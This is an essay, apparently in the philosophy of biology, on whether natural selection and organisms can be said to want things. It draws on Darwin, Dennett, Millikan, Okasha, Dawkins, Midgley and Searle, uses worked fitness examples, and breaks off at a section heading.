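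Darwin knew that the term "natural selection" suggested a chooser. In 1859 he wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that natural selection "is daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation. Darwin Online, which records the changes between editions, shows that he inserted the word "metaphorically" in 1860 and added a defence of the term in 1861. Some critics had objected that selection implies conscious choice by the animals that change, and even that the theory could not apply to plants because plants have no will. Darwin conceded that the term was literally a misnomer, but he replied that chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of elements without supposing that an acid chooses a base, and that nobody objected to an author who wrote that gravity rules the planets. He used "Nature" to mean only "the aggregate action and product of many natural laws".

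Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at the theory independently, complained in a letter to Darwin, *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866*, that intelligent readers kept concluding that selection needs someone to watch and choose. He blamed the term "natural selection", Darwin's comparisons with human breeders and Darwin's habit of personifying Nature. He also thought the metaphor was inaccurate, because nature mostly kills off the worst variants instead of picking out the best. He urged Darwin to adopt Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest".

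Darwin liked Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" but replied, in a letter published by the Darwin Correspondence Project, that it could not be used as "a substantive governing a verb". Biologists can easily write that natural selection preserves or rejects something, but the same sentence is awkward with "survival of the fittest" as its subject. Darwin was right about the grammar, but it is also part of the problem, because using "natural selection" as the subject of verbs like "reject" makes it sound like a person. In 1869 he added Spencer's phrase to a chapter heading and to thirteen places in the text, and kept "natural selection" as well.

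### Dennett's free-floating rationales

Daniel Dennett thought biologists need more than an occasional metaphor. In his theory of the intentional stance, we predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. He thought the theory applied to natural selection, among many other things.

One of Dennett's examples is a bird that nests on the ground. When a predator approaches, the bird flutters away as if it had a broken wing, and the predator follows it instead of finding the chicks. Von Bülow quotes the reasoning Dennett wrote out for the bird in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (2014). The chicks cannot defend themselves, and the predator will soon find them unless something distracts it. It would chase an adult that it thought it could catch, and it would think so if the adult seemed unable to fly. The bird need not understand any of this. Dennett asks who did recognise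 the rationale, if not the bird or its ancestors, and answers that it was Mother Nature, "that is to say: nobody".

He called such reasons "free-floating rationales". They explain why a trait evolved even though nobody had them in mind. In *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, Rouse summarises this view: organisms other than humans have reasons for what they do, but they cannot represent those reasons or give them to anyone.

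Dennett's main argument for talking this way is that biologists would otherwise miss a pattern. Someone could in principle describe every encounter between a bird and a predator in purely physical terms, but the description would be enormous and wouldn't show what the encounters had in common. The rationale does show this, and it also leads us to expect that the bird won't perform the display when there is no predator to fool.

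Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, also argues that explanations of minds and explanations of adaptations are the same kind of explanation, and that they seem different largely because the time scales are so different. He admits that selection has no foresight and only filters the variants that happen to arise, but he thinks human engineers differ from it only in degree. Some engineers are dull and habit-bound and will adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them, and no engineer responds perfectly to every reason for or against a design.

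Real designers sometimes miss good ideas, but even a mediocre engineer can reject a bridge on paper, because engineers can represent designs that don't exist. Natural selection can't eliminate a bad wing until some animal has grown one. Comparing selection to a designer gives us no reason to think that selection represents nonexistent designs to even a small degree.

### Does selection have beliefs?

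In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Ruth Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection gives traits purposes, but disagrees that we must treat selection as a rational agent to discover them. She argues that interpreting an animal as rational depends on a prior assumption about design. If an animal has behaved sensibly so far, we expect it to continue because we assume that selection or learning has shaped it to behave sensibly. If we knew that its sensible behaviour was an accident, we would have no reason to expect more. So it would be a mistake to explain design by interpreting Nature as rational.

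She also argues that selection has nothing like beliefs or inference. Saying that Nature wanted animals to see and believed that a lens would help only adds "wanted" and "believed" to the fact that lenses helped animals to see, and we could describe any organ in the same way.

The disagreement matters because Dennett thinks there is always some freedom in how we interpret an agent. If a man carries an umbrella, we can say that he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, or that he believes it will be sunny and wants shade. If we attribute a different belief to him, we can change the desire to match. Millikan replies that we cannot do this with selection, because it has no beliefs to change. What selection favoured can still be unclear, but only in particular cases. She mentions the peacock's tail, which biologists commonly regard as a compromise between flying and attracting a mate.

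Von Bülow reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether Mother Nature could ever be wrong. When a driver presses the clutch because he thinks it is the brake, we have to mention his mistaken belief to explain what he did. Suppose we likewise say that Mother Nature "believes" that good eyesight helps a certain animal to survive. This belief would be false if short-sighted animals left more descendants only because lightning happened to strike the others. That could easily happen to a few animals, but von Bülow thinks it is astronomically unlikely to happen to great numbers over many generations. We therefore never need a mistaken belief to explain why selection favoured a trait, and can simply say that the trait was useful.

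He somewhat overstates how reliable selection is. In small populations, chance can spread a slightly harmful mutation to every member. But this supports his conclusion, because the mutation spreads through luck, not misinformation. A better objection is that selection can seem to have outdated beliefs. Sea turtle hatchlings crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea and is now often a lit hotel, as if selection still believed the sea was brightest. But past facts explain this behaviour well enough without such a belief. Hatchlings that crawled toward the light used to reach the water, and they passed the tendency on.

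Von Bülow also doubts that selection itself has a function. It regularly spreads certain traits, but if a regular effect were enough for a function, everything with a regular effect would have one. He proposes treating selection simply as a filter for some quality, in this case success in reproduction. The bird's rationale is then a set of facts about what helps with what, for example that feigning an injury makes a predator more likely to follow. These facts can be real even if no one appreciates them. He admits that his arguments are persuasive rather than compelling, but he seems to have kept everything useful in Dennett's example.

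### Does selection aim at fitness?

Even if selection has no beliefs, it might behave as if it had a goal. The obvious candidate is increasing fitness, so we can check whether selection reliably makes populations fitter.

Suppose each member of a population plays one round of a game with another member chosen at random. If both cooperate, each leaves 3 offspring. If both defect, each leaves 1. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Offspring play as their parent did.

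If 90% of the population cooperates, a cooperator has an expected fitness of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, and a defector has 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Mean fitness is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. The formula used for the birds gives the cooperators' share of the next generation as 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 84%. Mean fitness then falls to about 2.82 because everyone meets more defectors. Repeating the calculation gives the following results.

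| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.82 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

If the share of cooperators is *p*, mean fitness is 1 + 3*p* − *p*². Defectors always do better than the cooperators around them, so *p* falls in every generation, and mean fitness falls with it. A breeder who wanted a population with high fitness would have removed the defectors at the start.

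The example assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Waite, Cannistra and Shou (2015), in *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation*, describe a population divided into separate groups. Defectors may use up a common good and cause the population to collapse, leaving small groups that differ by chance in how many cooperators they contain. Groups with more cooperators then grow faster, so cooperators can increase overall even though defectors do better within each group. Whether selection helps cooperators or defectors can therefore depend on how the population is arranged.

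Defectors left more offspring than cooperators at every step, but this doesn't show that selection aims at relative fitness instead. That supposed goal is only that whatever leaves more descendants becomes more common, which is just what selection is. We could invent a goal for a river in the same way, by saying that it aims to flow wherever it flows.

### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher proved his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which seems to contradict the example. Roughly stated, selection increases mean fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it cannot be negative. For types that breed true in separate generations, as in both examples here, the increase equals the variance divided by the mean fitness.

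The theorem holds exactly for the birds. Each type's fitness is 0.2 away from the mean of 1, so the variance is 0.04, and mean fitness rises by that amount, from 1 to 1.04.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the variance in fitness is about 0.325. Dividing it by the mean fitness of 2.89 gives a predicted increase of about 0.11, but mean fitness falls by about 0.07. The two differ because Fisher's theorem counts only the effect of having more of the fitter type, with each type's fitness held at its old value. If cooperators still had a fitness of 2.7 and defectors 4.6, the mean would have risen to about 3.00, as predicted. But the spread of defectors also lowers cooperators' fitness to 2.52 and defectors' to 4.36, which reduces the mean by about 0.19. Fisher counted such losses as deterioration of the environment, which here consists of the other players.

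The theorem therefore supports the claim that selection raises mean fitness when each type's fitness stays fixed, but not the claim that selection makes populations fitter in general. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha examined Fisher's theorem and other models and found no general theoretical justification for saying that selection maximises fitness. Even when mean fitness does rise, the theorem explains the rise by the variation already present, without reference to a goal.

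### Cycles

A chooser normally ranks the options. Someone who prefers mangoes to peaches and peaches to plums should also prefer mangoes to plums. The numerical values that von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned to options depend on this kind of consistency, which selection among bacteria can violate.

*Spatial structure*, a 2026 review, describes three kinds of *E. coli*. Producers make a toxin called colicin, which kills sensitive cells but not resistant ones. Sensitive cells outgrow resistant cells because resistance slows growth, and resistant cells outgrow producers, so each strain beats one other and loses to one other, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* reports that, when each strain grew alone, sensitive cells grew fastest and producers slowest in all three growth media tested. Growth alone would rank the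 strains in a stable order, but the toxin lets the slowest strain beat the fastest.

The outcome also depends on where the bacteria live. When biologists grew three such strains on solid plates, where cells compete mainly with their neighbours, all three survived for a week, or about 66 generations. In shaken flasks, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. A simulation suggests that this happens because the producers eliminate the sensitive cells, and the resistant cells then outgrow the producers. The sensitive cells would have beaten the resistant ones if they had survived.

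This doesn't quite prove that selection has no preferences. A person may prefer an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and the reverse in the sun, and selection might likewise rank strains differently depending on their rivals. But the person wants the same thing in both kinds of weather, such as to be comfortable. With the bacteria, the only constant is that whichever strain is fitter in those conditions spreads.

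Cycles can occur within a single line of descent. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, compared yeast from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 of one population. The middle yeast beat their ancestors and the latest yeast beat the middle ones, but the original ancestors beat the latest yeast. Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, explain that the ancestors carried a virus that gave them both a toxin and resistance to it. Once every competitor was resistant, the toxin was useless, and the yeast lost it. Resistance was then useless too, and they lost that. Each change was an improvement when it happened, but together they left the yeast vulnerable to their ancestors' toxin.

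It is unclear how common this is. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* found that all but a handful of evolved strains did better than their ancestors. But the researchers tested evolved and ancestral yeast separately against a third strain, not against each other, so they could have missed a cycle like the one Buskirk and colleagues found.

### What selection lacks

The yeast also show that selection lacks foresight. A breeder who expected the ancestors to return would have kept the resistance. Selection doesn't favor a harmful mutation because it could lead to a gain later. If two mutations would be very useful together but each is harmful alone, selection tends to eliminate carriers of either one before the two can combine. A population may still acquire both by luck, but not because the combination would be useful. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian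 Selection* quotes Richard Dawkins's description of selection as a "blind, unconscious, automatic process".

Selection has no stored target either. A breeder who wants hens that lay larger eggs can describe the hen she wants before any such hen exists, and she keeps that aim even if disease kills her best birds. A population contains only its present members and their genes. The genes are a record of sorts of what worked for their ancestors, but they don't specify what the population should become. Greig and Ono point out that when animals with good eyes move into dark caves, their descendants gradually lose their eyes. Nothing in the population stores sight as a goal and tries to restore it.

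It would also be hard to say what the target was. Selection makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping foxes. If a single Mother Nature wanted both, she would be working against herself. Von Bülow therefore suggests considering one population at a time, but the prisoner's dilemma shows that selection can work against the members of a single population too.

Finally, no state of selection counts as being satisfied. Selection for a trait stops when the members of a population no longer differ in ways that matter, because it then has nothing left to act on. In the prisoner's dilemma, that happens when everyone defects and mean fitness is 1, the lowest value possible in the game. If stopping counted as satisfaction, selection would be satisfied by the worst possible result. Selection also has nothing that could serve as liking, such as a rat's reactions when sugar reaches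 its tongue.

Most theories of desire therefore give little reason to think that natural selection wants anything. If a desire were just a disposition to bring something about, selection might have one, because it regularly makes fitter types more common. But that theory also counts a tendency to stutter as a desire. Michael Smith's version requires beliefs, and pleasure-based theories require pleasure, but selection has neither. Millikan and Papineau require a state whose function is to produce the actions that satisfy it, which selection also lacks.

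### Can selection tell two traits apart?

Biologists say selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, not for making a noise. Jerry Fodor argued, most fully in a 2010 book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, that selection cannot favour one effect over the other. Every heart that pumped blood in our ancestors also made a noise, so the animals with either trait were the same animals and left the same number of descendants.

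A breeder could select hearts for their pumping and not their noise, because she could have pumping in mind and would keep an animal whose heart pumped silently. Natural selection has no mind with which to make that distinction. Fodor allowed that laws of nature about which traits succeed could also determine which trait was selected for, but he thought there were no such laws, because a trait that helps in one setting harms in another. He concluded that the theory of natural selection cannot explain traits by what they were selected for.

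Elliott Sober had already given what is probably the best reply. He described a toy containing balls of several sizes, each size a different colour. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which are all green, fall through the holes to the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones, because their size lets them through. A small red ball would fall through too. It doesn't matter that somebody designed the toy, since a bed of gravel can also sort grains by size.

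The same reasoning applies to hearts. A heart's pumping carries oxygen around the body, but its noise does not. Some mechanical pumps keep patients alive with little or no pulse, while playing heartbeats through a loudspeaker would not help them. This reasoning doesn't require a law that pumping is useful everywhere, only that pumping, rather than the noise, kept animals with hearts alive.

Dennett partly agreed with Fodor. He too doubted that we can make sense of "selection for" without treating natural selection as if it had something in mind, but he thought we should treat it that way. One of his reasons was that it is hard in practice to tell what a trait was selected for. Millikan answers that poor evidence about the past doesn't show that nothing definite happened. Even if we never learn why some extinct animal had a crest, there may have been a definite reason.

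Sober's causal distinction can rule out thumping, but it may not always leave exactly one description of what selection favoured. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural surroundings are usually flies. Millikan denies that the purpose of the frog's visual signal is to report dark specks, because a speck helps the frog reproduce only if it is food. But she admits that it is vague whether the relevant cause is a fly, nutrition or certain proteins. One could also object that darkness does matter, because the frog uses it to find the fly.

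### What survives translation

We can test a statement about what evolution wants by trying to replace it with one about causes, descendants and functions.

| Statement | Translation | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Selection favours large beaks | Large-beaked birds leave more descendants because of their beaks | Nothing |
| The bird's display is for luring predators away | Birds that displayed in the past lost fewer chicks because predators followed them | Nothing |
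| Mother Nature noticed that eyes are useless in caves | In the dark, animals that spent less on eyes left more descendants | The noticing |
| Selection prefers resistant bacteria | Resistant cells outgrow producers, but sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones | The stable ranking |
| Evolution wants offspring | Heritable traits that lead to more descendants than rival traits tend to spread | The wanting |
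| Selection aims at the fittest possible population | None, because selection can reduce mean fitness | The whole claim |
| Evolution kept a harmful mutation because it would be useful later | None, because future usefulness has no effect on selection now | The whole claim |

"Evolution wants offspring" is harmless if the speaker only means the translation. But it also suggests that more offspring would be better from evolution's point of view. The defectors are a counterexample, because they spread even though their success left later generations with fewer offspring each.

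Biologists disagree about whether to keep such shorthand. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, reports that Okasha would stop treating selection itself as an agent, because doing so encourages people to think that it leads to ever-higher fitness and perfect organisms. Dennett complained that critics of this kind of language had given no embarrassing examples of biologists misled by it. Veit offers one from research on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some of its cells make a glue that holds them together in a mat on the surface of the broth, where they can get oxygen. Biologists called the cells that made no glue "cheats", because they benefited from the mat while weakening it. But these cells could also leave a doomed mat and start new ones, and groups whose life cycle included them did better than groups that had to get rid of them. Veit argues that calling the cells "cheats" made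 it harder to see that they could help in this way.

His example is about the cells that selection acts on, not selection itself, so it supports only a general suspicion of such language. The belief that selection always raises fitness is a more direct example, and anyone who believed this would expect the cooperators to win.

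## Do organisms want what they evolved to do?

Natural selection doesn't want anything, but some of the animals it has produced apparently do, and what they want can differ from what their behaviour evolved to achieve. For example, sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but a couple who use contraception want sex without having children.

### Why a behaviour evolved and what causes it now

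Biologists distinguish the ultimate explanation of a behaviour, which is why it evolved, from the proximate explanation, which is what causes it in the animal now. Both can be correct, but only the proximate explanation describes what happens inside the animal.

Worker honeybees don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs and leave the queen's alone. The ultimate explanation depends on how many males the queen has mated with. The chance that a son of the queen carries a copy of any given gene in a worker is 1/4. For a son of the worker's full sister the chance is 3/8, and for a son of a half-sister, who has a different father, it is 1/8. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, only about a tenth of the worker's sisters are full sisters, so the average for sisters' sons is 0.1 × 3/8 + 0.9 × 1/8, or 0.15, well below the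 1/4 for the queen's sons. A gene that leads workers to eat one another's eggs therefore tends to spread, because it leaves more food and care for the queen's sons.

"The workers want the queen's offspring reared" is a summary of this calculation. The proximate explanation is different and probably involves the egg's smell and the state of the worker's nervous system and hormones. Okasha says that the bee does not really want anything, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid, but the example doesn't require such a strong claim. Honeybees learn which flowers contain nectar, and a bee might want nectar. But for a worker to want the queen's sons reared instead of her own sisters' sons, she would have to represent whose sons they were. A worker that ate any egg with the wrong smell would get the same result without representing this.

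Other animals may want what their behavior evolved to do. Carolyn Ristau found that the broken-wing display of piping plovers depends closely on where the predator is and how it moves, and she argued that the plover wants to lead the predator away from its young. If she is right, the want is part of the proximate explanation of the display, and leading predators away is also the display's evolved function. But the evidence for the want has to come from how plovers behave, because the advantage of saving the chicks would be the same if the bird were following a fixed rule.

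### When the goal is not the function

Wright used plankton that change depth to keep the light around them constant to argue that a behaviour's goal can differ from its function. He thought the function could be either something that normally accompanies the goal or a later consequence of it. Okasha accepts only the first possibility. Suppose a behaviour achieves a goal, and achieving that goal has a further consequence that helps the animal survive. Then achieving the goal also helps the animal survive, so it can be called the function just as reasonably as the consequence can. Which one a biologist calls "the" function depends partly on which step in the chain of causes they choose.

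This argument is a problem for Okasha's own view that the plankton are probably avoiding predators. Many of those predators are fish that hunt by sight, and plankton are harder to see in dim water. If the dim light itself protects them, their safety results from reaching the goal, so keeping the light at that level could be the function after all.

Mayflies are a clearer case. A female finds water by the horizontally polarised light that its surface reflects. Glass, asphalt and dark, shiny car bodies reflect similar light, so mayflies also lay their eggs on them, where the eggs dry out and die. The light itself doesn't help the eggs, but for most of the insects' history it was a reliable sign of water. The function of the behaviour is to get the eggs into water, but the insect follows the light even where there is no water.

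One could say instead that the mayfly wants to lay its eggs in water and mistakes the car for a pond. Both descriptions fit its flight to the car, but they lead us to expect different behaviour once it lands. An insect that wanted water would have a reason to leave when it touched a dry surface. Mayflies often lay their eggs there anyway, which favours the description that doesn't involve wanting, although perhaps they can't tell that the surface is dry.

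### One animal, one purpose

If statements about what animals want are often just summaries of functions, biologists could talk only about functions. Okasha thinks they would lose something, because a function belongs to a trait, such as a meerkat's alarm call, whereas the goal of warning companions belongs to the whole meerkat. Someone who describes the meerkat as an agent therefore assumes what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall end. A list of functions doesn't imply this. The overall end is the animal's fitness, or perhaps its inclusive fitness, which also includes its effects on the reproduction of relatives.

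He takes the idea from human agency. A person's goals have to be more or less consistent, and the person's actions have to tend to further those goals. Everyone falls short sometimes, but if the conflicts are too many or too great, we can no longer say what the person is trying to do.

Some animals fall short in a similar way. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have a variant of the X chromosome with genes that prevent them from producing any sperm with a Y. A normal male passes his X to half of his offspring, so if he has 100, about 50 receive it. If the loss of sperm reduces a male's offspring to 80, all 80 receive his X, so the variant can spread even though he has fewer offspring. The fly's courtship increases his reproductive success, but losing half his sperm reduces it and gives him no benefit in return.

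An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there with its jaws. This makes a sheep more likely to swallow the ant, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. Unlike the ant's foraging, this climbing helps the parasite rather than the ant.

Okasha also imagines a gene that causes a mother mouse to kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, for instance if the surviving pups got more milk, and Okasha notes that the scenario is less far-fetched than it sounds. Biologists could explain why the killing evolved, but not by saying what the mouse was trying to achieve, because the killing leaves her with fewer offspring.

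Such conflicts are usually limited because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, for example, the two chromosomes of a pair normally have equal chances of being passed on. Okasha concludes that biologists who treat organisms as agents are usually picking out a real pattern that they would miss if they talked only about functions.

He is right about the pattern, but a biologist could also describe it without mentioning wants, by saying that nearly all of a meerkat's traits evolved because they raised its fitness. Unity of purpose is also not a test of whether an animal literally wants anything. If healthy ants want sugar, an infected ant presumably wants it too, even though the fluke makes the ant spend its nights on a blade of grass.

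### Selfish genes

The male fruit fly doesn't want to have only daughters, but a biologist could say that his X chromosome does. Richard Dawkins made this way of speaking famous in his 1976 book *The Selfish Gene*.

Dawkins (1981) gives "selfish" a technical meaning in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*. Something is altruistic if its behaviour increases the welfare of another such thing at the expense of its own, and selfish if it does the opposite. "Welfare" means chances of survival, so motives are irrelevant. Even an oak tree would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it, so that more light reached nearby saplings. Selfish genes can also produce unselfish animals. A gene that makes mothers care for their young is likely to survive in the bodies of those young, while a gene that makes mothers neglect their young is likely to die with them.

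The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in *Gene-juggling* (1979) that genes cannot be selfish "any more than atoms can be jealous, elephants abstract or biscuits teleological". She argued that a metaphor can become a scientific model only after someone has removed the parts that don't apply. Biologists who speak of "mechanisms", for instance, no longer imply that someone invented them. With selfish genes, the part to remove is conscious motive. Midgley thought Dawkins kept using it, as when he wrote that a gene leaps between bodies "in its own way and for its own ends". She also thought he needed it, because without conscious motive, selfish genes would not show that people are selfish.

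Dawkins answered that he had never tried to show that people are selfish, and that Midgley had ignored his definition of "selfish". Physicists similarly say that some particles have "charm" without meaning that the particles are charming. *The Selfish Gene* describes animals as machines "blindly programmed" to preserve selfish molecules, and Dawkins insisted that this was literally true if the key words were used as biologists define them. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, a later defence of the book, also finds no basis for reading its central message as a claim about the emotions of people, animals or genes.

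In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), Midgley apologised for her tone but kept her objection. She argued that a technical sense should be a narrower version of a word's ordinary meaning. "Selfish" ordinarily describes a motive, and Dawkins's definition leaves motives out, so she asked why he hadn't written "self-replicating" or "competitive". She also had a good answer to the comparison with "charmed" particles in physics. Nobody could read a sentence about charmed particles in the everyday sense, but many sentences about selfish genes can be read as expressing a familiar, cynical view of human nature. Dawkins had written of "ruthless selfishness" two pages before he gave his definition.

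Dawkins was right that the definition is clear and that the X chromosome meets it. Midgley was wrong to present human selfishness as his central point, but she was right that defining a word doesn't stop readers from thinking of its usual meaning. Dawkins himself later provided some evidence of this when, in his introduction to the 2006 edition, he asked readers to mentally delete a sentence from his first chapter. In it he had urged people to teach generosity because "we are born selfish", which doesn't follow from anything about genes. His definition refers only to effects on survival, so it gives no reason to say that genes want anything.

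### Is agent talk worth the risk?

The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, thinks what matters is whether the idea of an agent leads to predictions that biologists can test, not whether organisms or genes really are agents. Scientists constantly use models with unreal features. Physicists treat objects as if all their mass were at a single point, and ecologists use equations that allow for fractions of a rabbit. Biologists often begin by working out the best possible form of a trait, and "best" has to mean best for something with a goal. They can do this without believing that any real trait is perfect. Gardner also thinks people notice patterns more easily and solve logical problems better when they think about agents rather than gene frequencies.

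For example, if a queen mates only once, all her workers are full sisters, and a gene in a worker has a 3/8 chance of being in a sister's son but only a 1/4 chance of being in a brother. Someone who thinks of workers as "wanting" the males most closely related to them will quickly predict that workers in such species eat fewer of each other's eggs. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared many species of bees, wasps and ants in 2006 and found that workers stop each other from reproducing more often where they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. The prediction also follows from the fractions alone, without any mention of wants. Gardner could reply that somebody still had to think of comparing the fractions.

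Gardner is less convincing when he claims that Fisher's theorem identifies the organism as the agent and fitness as its goal. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit, 2021) reports Okasha's reply that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. The theorem would hold equally well for organisms with no goals.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called the agent's view of evolution "something of a trap" in a 2009 book. He accepted that it can be useful but thought people find it hard to stop using it. He borrowed the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of explaining every outcome of evolution by a hidden plan. He also objected, in a passage Veit quotes, that thinking in terms of agents leads people to expect a lasting beneficiary behind every trait, because an agent that pursues a goal over thousands of generations has to last that long, at least as copies. Evolution requires only that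 new organisms resemble earlier ones to some extent.

A model by Jeffrey Fletcher and Michael Doebeli shows that helping can evolve even when the help never goes to copies of the helping gene. Suppose two different genes, A and B, each cause a microbe to make a chemical that helps its neighbour. Making the chemical lowers the microbe's own fitness by 1 unit and raises its neighbour's by 3. No microbe can survive with both genes. If A-carriers always live next to B-carriers, and microbes with neither gene live next to each other, every producer gains a net 2 units and every non-producer gains nothing. Both genes spread, even though no carrier of A ever helps another carrier of A. A defender of agent talk could reasonably call this a fair exchange between two selfish genes, but we can do the whole calculation without that description.

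Veit's main worry is that describing genes and microbes as agents seems to explain more than it does. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions. If people readily see intentions in triangles, then feeling that we understand a gene or a microbe when we describe it as having a plan is poor evidence that we do.

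He gives another case like the *Pseudomonas* "cheats", from work that the biologist Corina Tarnita discusses. When food runs out, cells of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gather into a mound, and some turn into hardy spores. One "cheating" strain could make spores only alongside other cells, and in the laboratory it caused their cooperation to collapse. The cheats then gave rise to a new type that no longer depended on others, through new mutations rather than a reversal of the old defect, and this type became dominant. Tarnita recommends calling such cells "non-producers", because the word "cheat" leads people to expect nothing good from them.

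Veit gives only two examples, and both count more against the word "cheat" than against talk of agents in general, since a biologist could say a cell has a strategy without blaming it for anything. Gardner doesn't count the times when thinking about agents led biologists to a wrong prediction. Nobody in this dispute has compared the hypotheses that came from talk of agents with those that came from other methods.

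Veit accepts that agent talk about social insects seems to do little harm, because biologists already understand in detail how selection acts on them. It is riskier with microbes, because biologists may not yet know which cells benefit from a trait, or how. But he thinks agent talk may do little more than summarize what biologists already know in the cases where that knowledge makes it safe.

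## Is wanting a fact about a thing or a way of describing it?

Gardner thinks biologists can treat organisms as agents without deciding whether they really are agents. Dennett made the bolder claim that if we can reliably predict what something does by treating it as an agent, there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs and desires. His critics answer that he mistook a convenient way of describing things for a fact about them.

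### Three ways to predict a thing

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do. For example, we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation and needs, and predicts that it will act rationally.

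Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is warming up. From the physical stance, an engineer could calculate when a metal strip inside it will bend and break the circuit. From the design stance, a householder expects the boiler to stop at 20 °C because that is what thermostats are for. From the intentional stance, the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 °C and will turn off the boiler when it believes the room has reached that temperature. The intentional stance gives the right prediction, but it adds nothing to the design stance. If the strip has rusted in place, only someone taking the physical stance would predict that the boiler will keep running.

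Dennett (1971) says in *Intentional Systems* that someone could in principle predict a chess program's next move by tracing every electrical signal through the machine, but that this would be pointless labour. Someone who knew the program could instead follow its instructions by hand, but the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. An opponent can still narrow down the program's next move by asking which moves would be good for a player that wants to win. This rarely identifies a single move, but Dennett (1981) estimates in *True Believers* that only about half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

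### When does a useful description become true?

In 1971 Dennett said only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a chess computer worked as a way to predict its behaviour, and he called the decision to do so "pragmatic". By 1981 he was saying that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

This seems to count too many things as having wants. If we say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is there now, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it wouldn't move and chose its belief and desire to fit. But this seems to make desires depend on what the observer doesn't know. A good engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without mentioning wants, and Robert Nozick suggested that sufficiently clever Martians might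 predict us in the same way, particle by particle.

Dennett replied that a purely physical description misses a pattern. The Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he phones in an order for 500 shares. But he could have placed the order with many other movements, and the market would have reacted in the same way. All these movements are ways of buying shares, whether or not anyone notices. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. This is a good answer to the charge that desires exist only in the mind of the observer, but it doesn't show that wanting is only a pattern in behaviour.

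Dennett also denied that there is a sharp line between a thermostat and a person. A simple thermostat hardly has beliefs about heat, because the same device could be connected to a water tank and control the water level instead. If engineers give it an eye that recognises shivering people, teach it that Winnipeg is cold in December, and let it buy its own fuel, each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do and makes it more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of the room it heats. Dennett saw "no magic moment" at which it starts to really represent the world. He may be right, but a simple thermostat and a person could still differ in this respect, just as a newborn is not an adult even though no single moment turns a child into one.

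John Searle thought that a thermostat doesn't want anything. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compared a person who is thirsty after a day without water to a lawn that is "thirsty" because nobody has watered it. The person has what Searle called intrinsic intentionality, meaning that the thirst is about water regardless of how anyone describes it. The lawn only behaves as if it were thirsty, which Searle didn't count as even a weak kind of desire. He also recognised derived intentionality, which words have because people use them to mean things. According to SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university notes, a chess computer that "wants" to take a bishop has at most derived intentionality, which it gets from its programmers.

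Searle argued that if as-if desires counted, everything would have a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom. Dennett could reply that, as with the lectern, describing the water this way teaches us nothing about it. But he also mentions an electrician who protected a pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best path to the ground and can be tricked into taking another. Dennett thought the strategy works there "at least a little bit", so he had no clear reason to say that lightning wants nothing at all.

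Searle's view that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious also has problems. If whatever drew the cocaine users to the drug button, which they insisted delivered a placebo, could never become conscious, Searle would have to say it was not a desire, even though it did much of what desires do. To apply his test to animals, we would also have to know which of them can be conscious, which is at least as hard to find out as what they want.

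### Bennett's unity condition

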